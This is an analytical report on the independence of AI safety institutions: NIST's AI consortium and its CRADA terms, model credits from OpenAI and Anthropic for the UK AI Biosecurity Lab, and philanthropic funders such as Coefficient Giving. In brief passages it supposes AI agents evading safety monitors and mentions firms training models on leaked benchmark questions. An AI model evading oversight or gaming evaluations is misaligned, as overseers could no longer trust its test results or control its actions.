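NIST doesn't seem to have published what each member gave. In the statements NIST collected at the launch, members mostly expressed support. One of the more specific statements came from a company called Civic Hacker, which was contributing "personnel, software, prototypes, and memos". Amazon wrote that it looked forward to working with NIST and the other members, but didn't mention any particular staff, models or computing power.

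Each member also seems to have paid a small fee, which VentureBeat reported at the launch as $1,000 a year. It is unclear whether NIST still charges it. NIST doesn't mention a fee in the June 2025 version of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), in the FAQs that replaced them in July 2026, or on the current page for applicants. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks federal regulations, describes membership as free, but NIST hasn't confirmed that.

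The fee is too small to matter much for independence. If 290 members each paid $1,000, NIST would collect $290,000 a year, less than 3% of the $10 million the US Center received in fiscal year 2026. Staff time is worth much more. An employee earning $200,000 a year who spends one day a week on consortium work costs the employer $40,000 a year in salary, forty times the fee.

### What the law lets NIST accept

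Each member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a federal laboratory works with outside organisations, unless the law bars it from signing one, in which case NIST can make a separate arrangement. Under the U.S. Code, a laboratory may accept money, staff, services and property from its partner, and may provide all of these except money in return. NIST can therefore lend a member its scientists or equipment but can't use the agreement to pay for the member's time.

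This rule stops a laboratory from using a CRADA to subsidise a company, but in a consortium that includes small non-profits, it also favours members with more resources. Google can easily spare an engineer for a task group, while a civil rights organisation with two technology specialists may have to take one of them off other work. NIST could support such a member through a separate grant, but it doesn't seem to have a program for this.

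The U.S. Code also lets a laboratory use a partner's money to hire people who don't count towards the agency's staffing limits. This could help an office that struggles to recruit, but it would be a serious problem if a tested firm paid the salaries of the people who test its models. There is no public evidence that NIST has used the consortium in this way, and fees of $1,000 would pay for few evaluators.

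Companies keep the rights to inventions that their own employees make alone. In exchange, the government normally gets a free licence to use those inventions for research and other government purposes. If a laboratory employee helped make an invention, the laboratory can transfer ownership to the partner or give it an exclusive licence. The government then keeps the right to require the partner to license the invention to others on reasonable terms, according to the U.S. Code. These rules matter less here than when a drug company works with a federal laboratory, because the consortium mainly produces guidance and test methods, which are most useful when everybody can adopt them.

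Confidentiality is more important. A laboratory can't disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that a partner gives it under a CRADA. It may also withhold information that the joint research produces, for up to five years, if the information would have been confidential had a company supplied it. That is a long time in AI, since ChatGPT didn't exist five years ago. But the law permits this delay without requiring it, so NIST can publish such results at once. A result isn't confidential just because it embarrasses a company, although a company might argue that details of a weakness in its model are commercially sensitive.

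### What members get

Members join task groups, where they work with NIST's scientists on methods and draft guidance. They also get information that the public doesn't. On its page for applicants, NIST promises members a complete list of the consortium's current activities, with goals and outcomes. Members can therefore learn what NIST is working on, and try to influence it, before NIST publishes a draft.

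Members may also exchange test materials with the government. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the consortium among the partnerships that give the US Center access to private benchmarks, which are unpublished sets of test questions or tasks. The same partnerships let the Center share benchmarks it has improved. If a tested firm received those questions in advance, it could train its model on them, and a high score would then mean little. NIST hasn't said which members receive benchmarks, or whether it withholds the ones it uses to test their models.

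A tested firm probably benefits most from having a say in how the tests work. Suppose a task group is deciding how many times an evaluator should ask a model for help with a dangerous task. If the model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, an evaluator has a 2% chance of seeing one by asking once and an 87% chance by asking a hundred times. A company could argue for fewer attempts because testing is expensive, and it might be right. But fewer attempts would make every developer's models look safer, even if no one altered the results.

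Other members have their own commercial interests. Adobe joined partly to help write guidance on authenticating digital content, and offered lessons from its work on C2PA, a technical standard in that field. BABL AI sells audits of AI systems, and Credo AI sells expertise in managing AI risks. Their customers are more likely to need these services if NIST's guidance calls for outside audits or detailed records. Some of these interests conflict with those of the AI developers, who would have to pay for the audits.

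NIST doesn't let members use the consortium as an endorsement. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to a fixed statement, which makes clear that NIST doesn't evaluate or endorse commercial products through the consortium. Members can reshare NIST's announcements, but "any further public statements should not be made". They are to send NIST drafts of opinion articles and similar pieces for clearance before publishing them.

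The rule is a reasonable limit on advertising, since a company might otherwise imply that NIST had approved its model. But it also makes influence harder to detect. If a non-profit thought a large company had taken over its task group, the rule's wording would seem to bar it from saying so in public.

### Tracing a draft

Researchers could measure a company's influence by comparing what it asked for with what NIST published, but the records they would need don't seem to be public, even for the consortium's best-documented work.

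The consortium's members first met in person in December 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. By then it had more than 290 members, working on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. Some members presented findings on a voluntary template that organisations could use to report how they manage AI risks. The template was meant to accompany the Generative AI Profile, NIST's guidance on applying its general AI risk framework to generative AI.

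NIST's account of the meeting seems to be the last public record of the template, and it leaves out the text, the names of the members who worked on it and their disagreements. Other members presented work on testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and on safeguards meant to prevent such misuse. Companies whose models are tested have an obvious interest in both, but the account doesn't show whether they took part.

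In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency hadn't publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it was unclear what the group had been doing since its creation.

A draft standard on testing AI systems may be easier to follow. NIST calls it a "zero draft", a preliminary text meant to give standards bodies a head start. By March 2026, NIST had published an outline and asked for comments, but had not yet released the full text. In May it gave the work to a consortium task group. The finished draft will go to industry-led private standards organisations, so a company that loses an argument in the consortium may be able to raise it again there.

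Once the full text appears, anyone can compare it with the outline. A requirement that disappeared after the task group took over would be worth asking about. But unless NIST also publishes the members' suggestions, outsiders won't know who wanted it removed, or whether NIST's staff had found a better approach.

### The change of May 2026

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members. In its Federal Register notice, NIST (2026) attributed the change to a January 2025 executive order and the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI.

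The new consortium has six task groups.

| Task group | Its work |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Draft standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | A toolkit for assessing the risks and effects of AI |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Finding gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation and ranking them by priority |
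| Bias and limitations of generative AI | Work with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
| Documentation cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, AI systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Sharing ways to measure and evaluate AI that bear on chemical and biological security |

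The evaluation methods group gives members the most direct influence over the agenda, because its task is to identify which questions matter most. The chemical and biological group covers a subject on which the US Center tests models. NIST said it was "restarting" that group, so its work had presumably stopped at some point after the 2024 meeting.

Existing members didn't have to reapply, but they had to accept the new direction. NIST said in its press release that they "must sign an amendment" to their agreements, while the Federal Register notice used the milder "may be asked to sign". By late July, NIST had sent draft amendments to every original member with an active agreement. It hasn't said how many signed or what happens to those that refuse. An organisation that joined in 2024 to work on fairness would presumably have to accept the new terms or leave.

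NIST also gave itself more control over sensitive work. According to PolicyRisk, any research related to national security will take place in separate groups whose members NIST alone will choose. Those members will face additional security requirements, which NIST planned to settle later. NIST could use this power to keep a firm out of a group that designs tests for its models, or to admit the firm and exclude its critics. No criteria for these decisions seem to be public, and it isn't clear whether the chemical and biological group falls under the rule.

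NIST expected work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026. It seems to have published no results from the new groups by October, but it changed its description of the consortium again. NIST now invites organisations to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence", a term it uses in place of "AI" almost throughout the page for applicants, which it updated on 20 October.

The page lists 11 areas of expertise, down from 17 in 2023. NIST removed AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, and added security vulnerabilities. In the sentence where NIST once promised "open and transparent" work, it now promises only a place for members to work together. NIST may still do some of the work it no longer lists. For example, red-teaming could come under security or testing, and one of the six task groups deals with bias.

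This is the clearest change to the consortium's agenda on record, and NIST made it to carry out White House policy. There is no public evidence that any member used its contributions to the consortium to bring the change about. Companies that sell AI may well have welcomed the emphasis on adoption, and some may have lobbied for it.

### Does a large membership limit the big companies?

The consortium has about 290 members, so no single company is indispensable to it. If OpenAI threatened to leave over a draft it disliked, NIST would still have Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several universities to advise it. The members also disagree with one another. AI developers may want cheap and flexible tests, while auditors want thorough ones and civil rights groups want tests for discrimination. And NIST doesn't have to use what members offer.

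The number of members is a poor guide to who does the work. If the 290 organisations were split evenly, each of the six task groups would have about 48. Most of them would probably read drafts and comment occasionally, as in most large committees, while a few people did the writing. Whoever writes the first version decides what it covers and which terms it uses, and the others mostly react to it. A company that could spare three people for every group would have 18 people on consortium work, while a small non-profit might have one, who would have to choose a group.

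Large companies also have detailed knowledge that other members lack, including how they trained their latest models and which tests they have already tried. If a company's engineer says that a proposed test won't work on these models, a researcher at a public library or a housing charity can't easily check. The engineer may be right, and NIST wants companies in the consortium for this kind of knowledge. The best safeguard is another expert with different interests. METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate advanced AI models, can serve as that check to some extent. So can rival developers, though they won't object to a change that makes testing easier for all of them.

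Outsiders can correct some of this without joining the consortium, by responding when NIST asks for public comments. NIST received about 400 submissions on the security of AI agents, and in early 2026 it invited comments on draft guidelines for automated evaluations. But by the time a draft is published, its structure and most of its assumptions are already settled, and commenters can't respond to ideas that a task group dropped before publication.

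Open membership probably keeps any one company from controlling the consortium. It does much less to stop a few large companies from shaping the drafts they care about, and there is no public evidence on whether they have done so.

NIST could provide some of that evidence, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing how many people each member has assigned to the consortium. It should already know the numbers for OpenAI, METR and every other member because, according to the NIST FAQs, members must name in their agreements everyone who contributes to the consortium's work, even those who help only informally or briefly.

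## What does a company give when it pays in model credits?

Model credits cost a company less than the same sum in cash, and the recipient can spend them only on that company's models.

The main example is the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on 24 October 2026. Its largest private backers are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests.

### Who promised what

The AI Biosecurity Lab will use advanced AI to help Britain detect and respond to biological threats, including those that AI makes possible. It will first try to spot new threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), which also lists the backers' commitments.

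| Backer | Commitment | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | Funding | £100 million |
| OpenAI | Compute and model credits, trusted access to its most capable relevant models | £100 million |
| Anthropic | Model credits, trusted access, dedicated technical support | Up to £100 million |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research, and possibly access to its Gemini and science models | None |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its AI-biology models, technical expertise | None |

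Under trusted access, a developer lets organisations it has vetted use a restricted model. Developers restrict some biology models because the abilities that help design a vaccine could also help make a weapon.

The companies' share isn't cash, as Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out. HM Treasury called all of it "AI model credits", but the Cabinet Office's list also includes computing power and technical support. The mix affects what the companies really pay. An engineer whom Anthropic lends to the lab costs Anthropic a salary, while a credit costs it only the expense of running the model. (The sums are in pounds, although Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*, gives them in euros. His dollar figure of $134 million for the government's share fits £100 million.)

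The government gave no period for its own £100 million, and the Cabinet Office gave none for the credits either.

### What the credits cost the companies

With model credits valued at list price, the companies supply two-thirds of the announced £300 million. But a developer's list price has to cover research, training, staff and any profit as well as the cost of answering each request. Most of those other costs stay the same whether or not the lab uses the model.

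If each £1 of credit costs a company 40p in chips, electricity and other running costs, the £200 million in credits would cost the companies £80 million. (The 40p is an assumption for illustration and doesn't come from either company.) Adding the government's £100 million brings the total cost to £180 million, of which the companies would bear 44%. The government would therefore bear most of the cost, even though it contributes only a third of the total when the credits are counted at list price.

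The result depends heavily on the assumption:

| Assumed cost of £1 of credit | Cost to the companies | Companies' share of the total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10p | £20 million | 17% |
| 40p | £80 million | 44% |
| 70p | £140 million | 58% |
| £1 (list price) | £200 million | 67% |

These figures hold only if the whole £200 million is credits and the lab uses all of them. An unused credit costs the company nothing, so if the lab used only half the credits, the companies' cost at 40p would fall to £40 million, or 29% of the total.

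The cost could also be higher than 40p. When a company is short of computing power, a request from the lab may displace one from a paying customer, and the company loses the full price the customer would have paid.

Even if each £1 of credits cost OpenAI 40p to provide, its £100 million in credits would still cost it £40 million, about seven times the £5.6 million in cash it gave the Alignment Project.

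### What they are worth to the lab

Suppose the lab would have spent £30 million of its own money on AI models without the credits. The credits save it that £30 million, which it can now spend on scientists and equipment. The other £170 million in credits pays for uses the lab wouldn't have bought at list price. Those uses may still be valuable, but £170 million in cash would be worth more, because the lab could spend it on the same credits or on something it needed more.

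The lab may also struggle to use that much. If it had 100 researchers and the credits lasted five years, each researcher would have £400,000 of credits a year. Researchers couldn't use that up by typing questions into a chatbot, but they might if they ran thousands of AI agents day and night to design and compare proteins.

TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* described the credits as money for the companies' own models. The credits won't pay for a virologist, a DNA sequencer or a clinical trial, so the government's £100 million will have to cover these unless other donors do. The Cabinet Office also intends the lab to have philanthropic funding.

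This restriction could change the lab's agenda without any company asking for a change. Two projects might each cost £2 million. One tests airport waste water for new viruses, with £1.8 million going to staff and equipment and £200,000 to AI models. The other uses AI agents to search for vaccine designs, with £500,000 going to staff and £1.5 million to models. Once credits cover the models, the waste-water project costs £1.8 million in cash and the vaccine search costs £500,000. A director who thought the waste-water project twice as valuable might still choose vaccine searches, because the same cash would pay for three of them.

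Some of that tilt toward AI is intentional, since the government set up the lab to apply AI to biology. But free credits would encourage the lab to use AI even for problems where older methods work better.

Credits for general computing are less restrictive. A researcher with AWS credits from the Alignment Project, for example, can use them to run many developers' software. OpenAI's contribution includes some computing power, and that part is closer to cash if the lab may run Basecamp's models on it, but the Cabinet Office doesn't explain what the lab may run. Stan reported that the chipmaker Nvidia made a similar pledge earlier in October of $250 million in computing power for British AI safety research.

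### The terms that matter

A company can attach conditions to its credits. Neither the government nor the companies mentioned any for the lab in the announcement, but OpenAI's other offers to scientists give some idea of what such conditions might cover.

Model credits can come with a time limit. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced free use of GPT-Rosalind, the company's life-sciences model, for university labs. Each lab can have up to 30 user accounts for up to 12 months, according to a Russian-language news report, *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). Under a similar limit, much of the Biosecurity Lab's £200 million could expire before the lab had hired the people to use it, because the lab had no named director or site when the government announced it.

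How the company uses the recipient's data is another concern. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, which describes free ChatGPT access for up to 200,000 researchers, says that by default the company doesn't train its models on data shared through the program. The Biosecurity Lab will probably need a stricter promise, because it may handle unpublished genetic sequences or information about weaknesses in Britain's defences.

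The lab would also need to know who controls the price. If OpenAI doubled the price of a model, the lab's remaining credits would buy half as much of it. With cash, the lab could move to a cheaper supplier. Other terms of the credits could stop the lab from training its own model on a company's output, or from publishing flaws it found in the company's model.

### Tools that the lab could not simply buy

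For a biosecurity lab, access to the model may be worth more than the credits. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, it had not yet set a price and offered the model only to approved business customers in the United States, so a British public lab couldn't have bought it even with plenty of cash. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that customers also had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse and limit access to approved users.

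OpenAI widened access in May through Rosalind Biodefense, the program that will also serve the new lab. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that the institutions defending people against biological threats need tools as powerful as the advances that create those threats. OpenAI has a good case. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, was already using GPT-Rosalind to try to produce vaccines faster, including one for an Ebola strain that had no licensed vaccine.

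OpenAI also gives this access to other defenders. It covers the cost for selected developers, and non-profits and government-affiliated teams can apply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. The Biosecurity Lab might have got access to GPT-Rosalind without a special deal, though probably not £100 million in credits.

Supporters of credits can also argue that credits give a company no leverage over the payroll. If OpenAI paid half of the lab's salaries in cash, a threat to leave would put half of the jobs at risk. Withdrawing its credits would stop some projects, but the lab would keep its staff and equipment. It would also still have Anthropic's models if that company stayed, so a threat from either company is less serious than it would be if the lab had only one large supplier.

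### Dependence on two suppliers

Critics of credits worry more that the lab will find it hard to switch once it has built its work around the companies' models. Suppose the lab uses one of Anthropic's models to read hospital reports and warn the UK Health Security Agency of unusual illnesses. Its staff would spend months adjusting the model's instructions and measuring how often it missed an outbreak or raised a false alarm. A different model would make different mistakes, so the lab would have to repeat much of that work before the agency could trust the replacement.

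Once the credits run out, a lab that had been using £40 million of them a year would have to pay that much annually to continue at list price, which would use up the government's entire £100 million in two and a half years. The lab could negotiate a discount, use the models less or ask ministers for more money. In each case the companies would have a public customer that they might not have won in an open competition. Free trials often work this way, and a company can hope for that result while also sincerely wanting to prevent pandemics.

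How hard it would be to switch models depends on the task and how good the alternatives are. In OpenAI's own tests in April 2026, GPT-Rosalind scored 0.75 on BixBench, a benchmark for analysing biological data. The Decoder reported scores of about 0.7 for xAI's Grok 4.2 and 0.55 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On that benchmark, a lab would have lost little by switching from GPT-Rosalind to Grok but a lot by switching to Gemini. Developers have released newer models since, so the gaps may have changed. A benchmark also can't measure the work of rebuilding a warning system.

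Open-weight models are another fallback, because the lab could run them on its own computers and no supplier could withdraw them. In AISI's cyber tests, they were only months behind closed models. If the gap in biology is similar, a lab that switched to them would lose some ability but could keep working. Trying open-weight models regularly while the credits last would help, even though the companies' models would be free to the lab.

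A supplier might also be forced to cut the lab off. A British lab that relied on Anthropic's Mythos or Fable for outbreak warnings might have lost access to it when the US government imposed export controls on both models. The British government seems aware of this general risk. In the Treasury release that welcomed the companies' credits, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

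### Will the lab test its backers' models?

Neither of the two initial tasks the government has given the lab involves testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Treasury release leaves the testing of new AI systems to AISI. AISI also has its own biology team, and has advertised for someone to join it and help decide which new biological AI models and methods to investigate. On current plans, then, OpenAI and Anthropic are supplying a lab that will use their models rather than examine them.

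The two roles may overlap later. The lab's remit includes biological risks that advances in AI make possible, so its researchers might want to measure how much a chatbot helps someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. They would then be testing a backer's model, and might need the backer's permission.

The lab will also work with the medicines regulator, the MHRA, to inform regulation of AI-designed medicines. This could create a more immediate conflict of interest, because OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind partly for drug discovery, and its customers would benefit from quick and inexpensive approval. Even if the lab's scientists gave the MHRA honest advice, they could be too optimistic about AI-designed drugs because they would work daily with the tools that design them.

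Credits for one public body could also affect another. If AISI found a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, ministers would know that a strong public response might annoy a company that had promised the Biosecurity Lab £100 million. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the government has mixed AI security with company partnerships before. In February 2025, the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both AISI's present name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

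The lab is to be an independent non-profit, which should give it some distance from ministers. AISI is part of a government department, so the Cabinet Office's comparison of the two is mainly about attracting technical talent and moving quickly. The lab's independence from its suppliers is a separate matter, and will depend partly on who appoints its director and board and who negotiates with the companies when the credits run low. The government didn't explain any of this in the announcement.

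The Cabinet Office also promised a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and the third sector, and said it would give details later. It didn't say whether employees of OpenAI or Anthropic could join, or whether the committee would have any say over which models the lab uses.

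## Are philanthropic and venture funders independent of the AI companies?

Some of the donors behind these funders have invested in AI companies. Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortunes support two of the main philanthropies in AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. Their philanthropies pay for research that could embarrass AI companies, and there is no public evidence that either man has used grants to protect an investment.

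Of the two, only Schmidt backs the Alignment Project, through his organisation Schmidt Sciences. Moskovitz gives mainly through Coefficient Giving, which isn't one of the project's sixteen backers. But Coefficient is the largest philanthropic funder in the field, and in 2026 it gave $160 million to a non-profit co-founded by AISI's chief scientist.

### The six private backers

Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife, Wendy, in 2024 to fund research on space, climate and biology as well as AI. By the time it joined the Alignment Project, its own AI safety program had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025). In 2026 it invited proposals on why models, despite their developers' safety measures, still learn goals that fail under pressure or in long interactions (Oregon State University, *2026 Science of Trustworthy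 AI Grant*). AISI's research agenda covers similar questions.

Eric Schmidt's shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, were worth over $5.3 billion in 2019, according to his Wikipedia article. Anthropic listed him among the investors in its $124 million funding round of 2021, along with Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led the round. These records don't show what any of the three men owns now.

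If a damaging study cut an AI company's share price by 5%, a donor holding $1 billion of its shares would lose $50 million, about five times what Schmidt's safety program had awarded by mid-2025. Few studies move a share price that much, so a shareholding gives a donor little reason to block any particular grant. The shareholding might matter more when the donor decides whether to fund a campaign for strict regulation.

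Schmidt Sciences has closer ties to the Alignment Project than the project's website shows. It has funded research by two of the project's seven advisers, Zico Kolter and Yoshua Bengio. It also offers researchers in its own safety program access to OpenAI's models, which it says OpenAI provides. Part of what a philanthropy gives away can therefore depend on a company whose models government institutes test.

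Much less is public about the other five backers. The project's website names them but doesn't say where their money comes from or whether they own shares in an AI developer.

- **Renaissance Philanthropy** has one known task in the Alignment Project, to help administer OpenAI's grant, so it is working there with a tested firm's money.
- **The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund** and **Halcyon Futures** provide philanthropic money. How independent they are depends on who their donors are, and AISI hasn't named them.
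- **The Safe AI Fund** and **Sympatico Ventures** are venture investors, which normally have to earn a return for the people whose money they manage.

### Investors who could profit from the research

The Alignment Project planned to attract venture capital for businesses that would help companies adopt AI safety tools. A notice to start-ups, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, gave a funding range from $100,000 for a very young company to $1–2 million. It named Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, as a collaborator. It also named Google DeepMind, which isn't on AISI's list of backers, so the notice's other details may also be unreliable.

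Suppose a venture fund paid $100,000 for 2% of a start-up whose software monitors AI agents for dangerous behaviour. If the start-up later sold for $500 million and the fund still held its 2%, the fund would receive $10 million. A study showing that the software's method worked would help the fund, while one showing that agents could evade it might make the shares worthless. If the fund also belonged to the coalition, it would have a reason to score the first study above the second. It might also see a competitor's research plan, because applicants agreed to let AISI's partners process their data.

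The fund's interests wouldn't always match those of the tested firms. A law requiring developers to monitor their agents would cost OpenAI money and bring customers to the start-up. But OpenAI might be one of those customers, or might want to buy the start-up, which could make the start-up's founders reluctant to criticise OpenAI in public.

All this may be hypothetical. No investment made through the program seems to be on public record.

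### The dispute over NIST and RAND

In the United States, a dispute over how NIST chose outside groups for AI safety research also raised questions about philanthropic money.

On 2 November 2023, the day NIST called for consortium members, its staff told the House science committee that the agency intended to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. It hadn't held a competition or published a notice. A committee spokesperson described the conversation in a Politico report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, and said NIST then failed to mention the plan at a public meeting on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

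Three Democrats and three Republicans on the committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on 14 December. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, lists Jay Obernolte among the signatories. He later wrote the bill to make the US Center permanent. The signatories objected to the lack of competition and to the quality of some AI safety research, which they said often lacked evidence for its claims. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that they were also concerned that outside groups might not be open about their research. They cited a report on AI and biological risks by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, as an example of work that hadn't gone through academic peer review.

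The letter didn't name the two groups, but two unnamed people told Politico that RAND was one of them. NIST wouldn't confirm it, and RAND didn't answer Politico's questions. Earlier that year, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given RAND over $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. Senior RAND staff had also contributed extensively to the executive order that gave NIST its new AI tasks. If Politico's sources were right, NIST was about to pay RAND, whose AI work Open Philanthropy was funding, to help carry out an order that RAND's own staff had helped shape.

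The quoted parts of the letter concern NIST's procedure and the quality of the research, and don't mention donors. Politico's unnamed sources said committee members were also worried about Open Philanthropy.

NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process", had made no decisions and maintained its scientific independence. In another statement, which AIPressRoom quoted, NIST confirmed that it had received the letter and said it would respond "through the appropriate channels". NIST doesn't seem to have published a written reply, and it isn't clear whether it ever made either award.

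A competition would have addressed the complaint about procedure, but it might not have reduced the donor's influence. If one philanthropy funds most of the groups that can do a certain kind of research, one of its grantees will often win a fair competition. In this case, though, the government would have paid the donor's grantee. NIST could have turned RAND down without losing any of its own budget, so Open Philanthropy had less leverage than a donor who co-funds a public program.

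### AISI's chief scientist and the $160 million grant

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, also raised money for it. Irving (2025) wrote on social media in November that he and AISI's alignment team had reviewed over 800 applications and found about 100 "very promising", but were £13–17 million short, and he asked for donors. The £12 million that OpenAI, Microsoft and others added by the following February nearly covered the shortfall. This fits OpenAI's account that its money paid for proposals AISI's reviewers had already approved, although OpenAI may have been in talks with AISI before Irving's appeal.

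By June 2026, Irving was launching a non-profit called Resolution (originally Sequent). His co-founders included two members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution hopes to combine mathematical theory with experiments to find stronger reasons to believe that an AI system is safe before anyone builds it. It plans to use AI for much of the work.

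Coefficient's grant to Resolution came a few weeks later. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it consists of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The Alignment Project's £27 million, which sixteen backers gave to sixty projects, is about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant. Coefficient's full $160 million is more than four times that amount.

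Neither condition on the $52 million concerns what Resolution finds. But Coefficient is its only funder for now, so Resolution would have trouble replacing the money if a disagreement ended the funding. Resolution hopes to add other funders once it has results.

The date Irving left AISI isn't public. Resolution still described him as AISI's chief scientist in its founding post, but he had left by August, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him for its podcast. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and Pirate Wires reported it on 10 July, so the talks must have started by the end of May, possibly while Irving was still at AISI.

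The British civil service's Business Appointment Rules let a department place conditions, such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying, on a job that an official takes soon after leaving. DSIT doesn't seem to have published any decision about Irving or his colleagues, so outsiders can't tell what conditions, if any, they received.

There is no evidence that Irving favoured Coefficient while he was at AISI, and Coefficient had no formal part in the Alignment Project. But he and his team left having read hundreds of research plans and knowing which shortlisted teams had not received a grant. That knowledge would help Resolution recruit. It could also help the roughly 40 shortlisted teams that AISI didn't fund, because Resolution is meant to pass on part of Coefficient's grant to other researchers.

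Philanthropic organizations hired people who had run AISI's grant program, which philanthropy had not funded. Their departure may help explain why AISI didn't open the second round it had promised for that summer. If so, the hiring weakened a public program.

### A counterweight to company money

Supporters of philanthropic funding can point to Resolution's reasons for staying outside the AI companies. Its founders think safety research inside the companies has converged on too few approaches, and they want to be free to "yell" if they find alignment is harder than the companies believe. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development had already passed. He also said he had disagreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, since about 2018 about whether good behaviour in today's models will extend to much more capable ones. A company might pay for research by someone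 with those views, but it would have more reason than Coefficient to stop paying if the results became inconvenient.

Philanthropic funding has also become large enough to matter. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is about 13 times what it spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, and 21 times OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project.

Resolution still depends on the companies because it expects to use their most advanced models for its research. It knows that they may not share a new model with an outside group that lacks strong security. A company that disliked Resolution's findings could make access slower or more expensive without affecting Resolution's funding.

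More of the philanthropic money may soon come from the companies' success. When it announced its grant, Resolution wrote that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's planned public share sale might bring a lot of new money to non-profits working on AI safety. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and predicts that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation will be the main channels for this money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* says that many Anthropic employees seem to think their shares will keep rising, and that would-be buyers reportedly struggle to find any willing to sell. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) The longer employees wait to sell, the more a philanthropy that relies on them stands to gain from a rise in Anthropic's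 share price.

### Donors with similar beliefs

Critics of philanthropic funding worry more about the funders' beliefs than about their shares in AI companies. Many AI and biosecurity researchers have argued, to Politico or elsewhere, that effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with limited resources, overemphasize possible catastrophes and draw attention away from harm that AI already causes. Politico counted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, among the movement's members and described Open Philanthropy as a major funder of effective altruist causes.

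The money comes from few sources. Coefficient adopted its current name in November 2025 because it had begun to work with more donors, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), but Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of its funds. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Tallinn is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so all three funders depend on men who invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. A researcher turned down by one funder could apply to the others, but they might hold similar views about which risks matter.

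Coefficient has given more than $580 million to build the field of AI safety, including $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. It has been open about wanting to influence policy. In 2024 Berger wrote that without its grantees, "policymakers would have been slower to act" after ChatGPT appeared.

Whether this counts as steering public research depends on what the institutes would have studied otherwise. Governments have their own reasons to care whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon, and donors who share that concern may only have helped them act sooner. But if donors have spent a decade training most of the available experts, a government that hires those experts will also take on many of their priorities. Irving's career fits both accounts. He worked on AI debate before he joined AISI, AISI's agenda featured it prominently, and Coefficient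 now pays for him to continue it at Resolution. Coefficient could fund people whose ideas it already liked, so it didn't need to ask AISI to change its agenda.

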